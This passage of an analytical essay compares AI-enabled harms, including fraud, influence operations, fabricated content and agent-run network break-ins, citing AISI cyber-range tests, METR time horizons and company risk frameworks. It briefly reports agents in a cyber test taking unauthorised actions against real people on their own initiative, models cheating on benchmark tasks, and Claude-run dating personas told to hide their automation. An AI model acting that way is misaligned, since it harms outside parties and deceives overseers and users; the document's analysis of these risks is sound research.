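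Some operations try to silence people instead of persuading them. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) describes a Chinese effort that used thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. This can work without persuading any reader, so measures of engagement would miss it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

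Hackenburg and colleagues' study with debaters cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Reply rates from these conversations would be more useful than another survey experiment, because they would show how many people talk to a political chatbot without being paid.

### Whether attention or supply is the limit

The lack of engagement fits the argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They argued that misinformation was already plentiful, that most people see little of it, and that those who want it can easily find it, so additional misinformation would mostly go unread. They also doubted that better writing or personal targeting would make much difference.

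Later evidence supports much of this argument. Personal targeting added less than half a point in the largest experiments, and the operations above could produce comments far faster than they could find readers. The argument is weaker on persuasion, since models are now more persuasive than campaign videos and expert debaters once people are paying attention. It also concerns what people choose to read, so it applies less to fake accounts in places where people already spend time.

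*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents will coordinate, join online communities, copy how members behave and create a false impression of agreement. A parent in a local group might ignore one stranger's post about a vaccine but take notice when thirty apparent neighbours say the same thing over several months. The number of accounts is part of what persuades the parent, who sees the posts without looking for them.

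In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder and Badji (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms of AI agents were running influence operations at scale, although the technology needed is improving and becoming easier to get. They distinguish swarms from networks of fake people managed by a central operator, and the known cases look more like these managed networks. A swarm would need more planning than anything else in this section, because its agents would have to keep their stories consistent and adapt together for months. A documented operation whose fake accounts drew in thousands of real people would make the sceptics' case look much weaker.

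Operators can also get around the attention problem by planting material for chatbots to find, because the user has already asked a question and the chatbot does the searching. In 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of its tests. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found such claims in only 5% of answers, mainly on subjects that reliable sources had barely covered. The difference probably depends heavily on which questions the testers asked. If chatbots repeat these claims mainly when reliable sources are scarce, an operator would gain most from obscure topics, where a few planted pages may be all that a chatbot finds.

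### Detection and disclosure

Platforms can often detect an operation without knowing whether AI wrote the text. The accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT all dated from late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted very little. Several quoted the same post within hours of accounts from the tariff campaign. Better writing would not have hidden these signs. X appears to have suspended the accounts independently of OpenAI's investigation.

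Convincing accounts are therefore scarce, as bank accounts are for scammers. Members of the data-centre group used ChatGPT to edit work reports that discuss building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not connect them. A model can help with the personas, but an account still needs time to gain a history and followers.

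Banning operators from a chatbot has a more limited effect, because they can return or switch to open models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists an operation called "Stop News" as a repeat offender. Platforms also cannot rely on developers' models to refuse ordinary political persuasion. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models agreed to argue the assigned side in all but one conversation.

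Disclosure rules require people or companies to say when AI is involved. Since 2019, California has banned misleading people about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act also prohibits some manipulative systems, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A campaign that slightly shifts a million people's opinions might not meet that test for any one of them.

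Labelling an argument as AI-generated may not make it less convincing. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI changed opinions as much as one that claimed to be human. Disclosure could matter more against flooding, because readers would be much less swayed by thirty comments from seemingly angry neighbours if they knew that one program had written them all. But covert operators have strong reasons to ignore a disclosure rule, so platforms would still have to find their accounts.

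## What the ability to carry out long tasks adds

A harm that doesn't depend on AI systems being able to carry out long tasks can still grow once they have that ability. Scammers emptied bank accounts long before language models existed, but an agent that could run a whole scam, from finding the victim to moving the money, would let one criminal run many more scams. The table compares what this ability adds to each of the four families of harm, with a network break-in for contrast.

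| Harm | What the AI system does | Who supplies the plan | What a failed attempt costs | What long-task ability would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Writes messages, clones voices, keeps conversations going | The criminal, often from a playbook | Usually cents, but more if it exposes a bank account | Could replace the people who pick targets, close the deal and move the money |
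| Harmful advice | Answers a question or agrees with the user | Nobody | Nothing, because nobody is trying to cause harm | Probably little |
| Fabricated content | Invents a fact, a court case or a package name | Usually nobody | Nothing, except to an attacker who registers invented names | Agents could check more facts, but also act on false ones |
| Mass influence | Writes posts, articles and replies | The operator | Almost nothing, unless a platform links the accounts | Could coordinate many accounts for months |
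| Network break-in | Chooses and carries out many dependent steps | The AI system, once it has a goal | Possibly the whole operation | Makes the attack possible without a skilled person |

The ability to carry out long tasks changes harmful advice least, because one bad reply can hurt someone and a model that plans well can still misread a message. A capable agent might check the next day whether a user in crisis had called a doctor. It might also plan weeks of conversation to keep the user talking, if its training had rewarded that. But the delusional conversations described earlier lasted for months without such a plan.

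The ability to carry out long tasks could reduce or increase the harm from fabricated content. Agents can look up citations, but they can also act on a false fact before a person sees it. Suppose a model gives a false fact in 2% of its answers, and users act on a quarter of those false answers without checking. An agent that acted on every answer would take four times as many mistaken actions at the same error rate.

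### Planning that people supply

Fraud and mass influence take a lot of planning, but people do most of it, so the AI system's share of the work doesn't require long plans. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and for impersonating the police. ChatGPT could help with the text for all of these, but people still had to recruit workers and arrange payments.

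The need for human planners limits how far such a group can grow. In the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues described, about 260 of 300 staff found victims and chatted with them. A model that only writes the next message could in principle replace most of the 260. But if it brought in ten times as many trusting victims, the remaining jobs, such as getting victims to pay, might require 400 people instead of 40, which is more than the division's original staff. An agent that could do those jobs would remove this limit, although the syndicate would still need bank accounts.

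Similarly, an agent could take over the coordination of an influence campaign, but it couldn't make people read the posts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian network, that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. OpenAI found that the campaign's impact depended largely on how well the accounts were coordinated and how many people they reached.

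### Agents that run several stages

The most worrying possibility is an agent that finds targets, talks to each one and adapts, which would combine the breadth and depth that Carlini and colleagues described. Several cases from 2026 partly fit this description.

In one case, a Chinese studio built a network of more than 20 dating apps with Anthropic's model Claude and filled it with fake people. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, according to Gulf News' *4,700 fake AI dating profiles talked to 25,000 people*. That is about 94 messages per user. A person writing one message a minute for ten hours a day would write 8,400 in two weeks, so the studio would have needed about 280 people to send as many messages.

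The model wrote the personas' replies itself, but this required little planning. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Firm Used Claude To Create Thousands of AI Dating Personas* reports that the personas' instructions set out the stages of each conversation and told them to hide that they were automated. Hired workers made up about a quarter of the profiles and handled video calls. The studio also earned money without a skilled closer, because users bought coins in the app to keep messaging. The figures measure contact, not losses, so the harm to each user is unclear. But they show that a model can now handle the daily chat at scale, which insiders in the scam compounds had considered too expensive.

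Other operators still combine manual prompting with automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its staff wrote some prompts by hand and left other conversations to an automated chatbot.

Shivam's *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* describes how a French advertising agency automated much of an influence campaign. The agency created about 70 fake local news sites, with matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. Claude wrote articles in a fixed format that software could publish directly, and it could rewrite one story for readers with different politics. People still chose the aims and narratives. Anthropic found at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but producing articles was never the main obstacle, and most attracted little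 genuine engagement.

Agents have gone further in data theft and extortion. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming a core tool in cybercrime, Anthropic warns* (2025) describes a 2025 case in which one attacker used a coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, in a month. The agent scanned networks, stole passwords and analysed the stolen data to decide how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000, according to an adviser cited in The National's *AI agents are helping criminals to commit cyber crimes more cheaply* (2026).

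Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent attack on a software company, in which criminals extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Agents did nearly all of the work. Thefts like this could lead to many short-horizon harms. Carlini and colleagues' experiment with the Enron emails assumed that a criminal already had them, but an agent that can carry out long tasks might be able to obtain such emails itself. One break-in could then provide material for thousands of scams, each with a planning depth of one.

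Even so, people remained involved in all of these operations. In the network attacks that Anthropic investigated, people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they are weak evidence of what typical misuse looks like. Google had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but thought they might be moving toward doing so, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). A researcher at the security company Kaspersky told The National that an agent that can write convincing messages may still be unable to complete every stage of a scam unsupervised.

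### When one mistake can end an attack

A failed scam message rarely stops the scammer from sending another, but an attacker's careless step inside a company's network may alert its defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies such attacks on simulated networks.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended network. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10. If each step had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 96.3% for the first version and 98.4% for the later one, so an improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the success rate of the whole attack.

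The December results were much stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a better-defended network, where the institute had planted no route for the models to find. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

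With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 74%, but even that is very high for a long chain of dependent steps. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools when something didn't work, so they could recover from many of their mistakes. The simple formula for chains leaves out this kind of recovery.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections. A setup error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. The network also had automated protection but no security staff to respond to suspicious actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's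 National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

The lack of security staff matters most for the comparison with fraud, because it meant that mistakes had few consequences. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the attack in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run of 15.4 hours would have escaped notice about 45% of the time, compared with about 11% for GPT-6 Astra's typical run of 42.6 hours. Faster models would therefore be more dangerous even if they were no better at each step.

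A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, about as much as 11,000 of the scam conversations that Squire simulated. If only one company in 100 were vulnerable, an attacker would spend about $16,800 on computing for each successful break-in, far less than some ransom demands. Each attempted break-in would then count as a single attempt in Herley's model, and criminals could repeat it as they repeat emails. The attempts would not be fully independent, since a company that caught one attack could warn the others.

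The ability to carry out long tasks also makes possible harm that no person planned. AISI disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and chose those actions themselves. In fraud, harmful advice, fabricated content and mass influence, by contrast, any plan comes from a person.

### Comparing many small losses with one catastrophe

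One way to compare frequent harms with rare ones is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose AI-assisted fraud takes $500 from each of a million people every year, and an AI-run cyberattack that would do $100 billion of damage has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Both have an expected loss of $500 million a year.

The fraud figure could come from imperfect surveys and police records, but the 0.5% chance of the cyberattack would be somebody's judgment. The expected loss from the cyberattack would fall to $50 million if the true chance were 0.05%, and rise to $5 billion if it were 5%. Two people who disagree only about that chance can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which problem is bigger.

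Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such judgments from 272 experts. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. They put the chance above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

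The ranking doesn't separate harms that need long plans from those that don't. The experts' category of dangerous capabilities includes both persuasion and cyberattacks, and false information was also among the five most severe risks. Small losses could add up to a catastrophe by this definition. If losses are added up over the five years, an additional $20 billion a year in AI-caused fraud would reach $100 billion. That yearly amount is under 5% of the $442 billion that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimated was lost to all scams in 2025, although its estimates are very uncertain.

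People also disagree about whether equal expected losses are equally bad. A bank can refund $500, and a society that loses money to fraud every year can learn what works against it. After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody to pay compensation and no second chance to learn. But people are already dying by suicide and losing their savings, and some critics see talk of AI takeover as a distraction from these harms.

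Baum (2024) answers in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* that present harms deserve attention but don't justify ignoring takeover. Extreme risks can be worth studying even when experts agree they are unlikely, because the experts may be wrong. Baum lists six capabilities that might enable a takeover, including planning towards distant goals, manipulating people and hacking. In 2024, language models fell well short of what a takeover might need, so Baum thought strong restrictions might be unwarranted until warning signs appeared. The December network results look like such a sign for hacking, though breaking into a simulated company is still far from a takeover.

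For someone deciding where to spend money, the amount of harm that extra spending would prevent may matter more than the total size of each risk. If another $10 million would prevent $50 million of fraud but reduce the expected loss from cyberattacks by only $5 million, it would be better spent on preventing fraud, even if cyberattacks are the larger risk. Few estimates of this kind exist for either risk.

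### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of long-task ability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. This is not how long a model can work alone, as one of the researchers explains for METR (2026). A model might take ten minutes over a task that takes a person two hours.

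The measure has become less precise as models have improved. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

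Even a precise time horizon would be little guide to the harm from one message. The senior researcher in the Braunschweig phishing study took seven minutes to write each personalised email. A model with a one-hour horizon could already do a task of that length, and growth to ten hours doesn't show whether more people would click. METR (2026) designed its tasks to measure research and software engineering skills, which differ from the skills needed to persuade a stranger.

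The 50% threshold doesn't suit either kind of harm very well. A fraudster can make money if one email in a thousand works, while an attacker who gets only one chance at a network may need a success rate far above half. Time horizons are more relevant to an agent that runs a whole fraud, but they don't measure whether victims believe the agent or whether a bank stops the payment.

Tests for short-horizon harm need to measure other things, such as click rates, changes in opinion and the share of dangerous replies. AISI has also developed a way to measure how much models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. A developer that tested only long-task ability could overlook a model that was poor at planning but very good at deceiving people.

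### What company frameworks and laws count

Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. An earlier version also tracked persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

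OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it judged that the risks didn't meet these criteria. It deals with them instead through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That view is reasonable for a harm that depends on platforms, banks and voters as well as on the model. But removing persuasion means that a large increase in a model's persuasiveness would not by itself trigger the framework's safeguards.

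In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing. The old framework's highest threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. No experiment described here comes close to that threshold. But it is based on the success rate of a single attempt, and mass influence also depends on the number of attempts. A chatbot that changed the vote of one user in 200 would fall far below the threshold, but with ten million users who vote, it would change 50,000 votes.

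By contrast, OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks explicitly refers to long tasks. One way for a model to reach the highest level is to devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached this level.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice on persuasion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold for this covers a model that could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Studies by Akbulut and colleagues provided a way to test for such a model.

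European law comes closer to taking volume into account. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems depends on significant harm, but under its separate rules for general-purpose models, the European Commission can consider the number of registered users when it decides whether a model poses a systemic risk. The Act also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 business users in the EU. Reach matters under these rules because a widely used model can spread harmful effects at scale. The accompanying 2025 code of practice also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

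The number of users is a good indicator of the scale of harm from bad advice and fabricated content, since more conversations mean more mistakes. It is less reliable for fraud, because a scam group that runs an open model on its own computers may count as one user or none, however many people it contacts.
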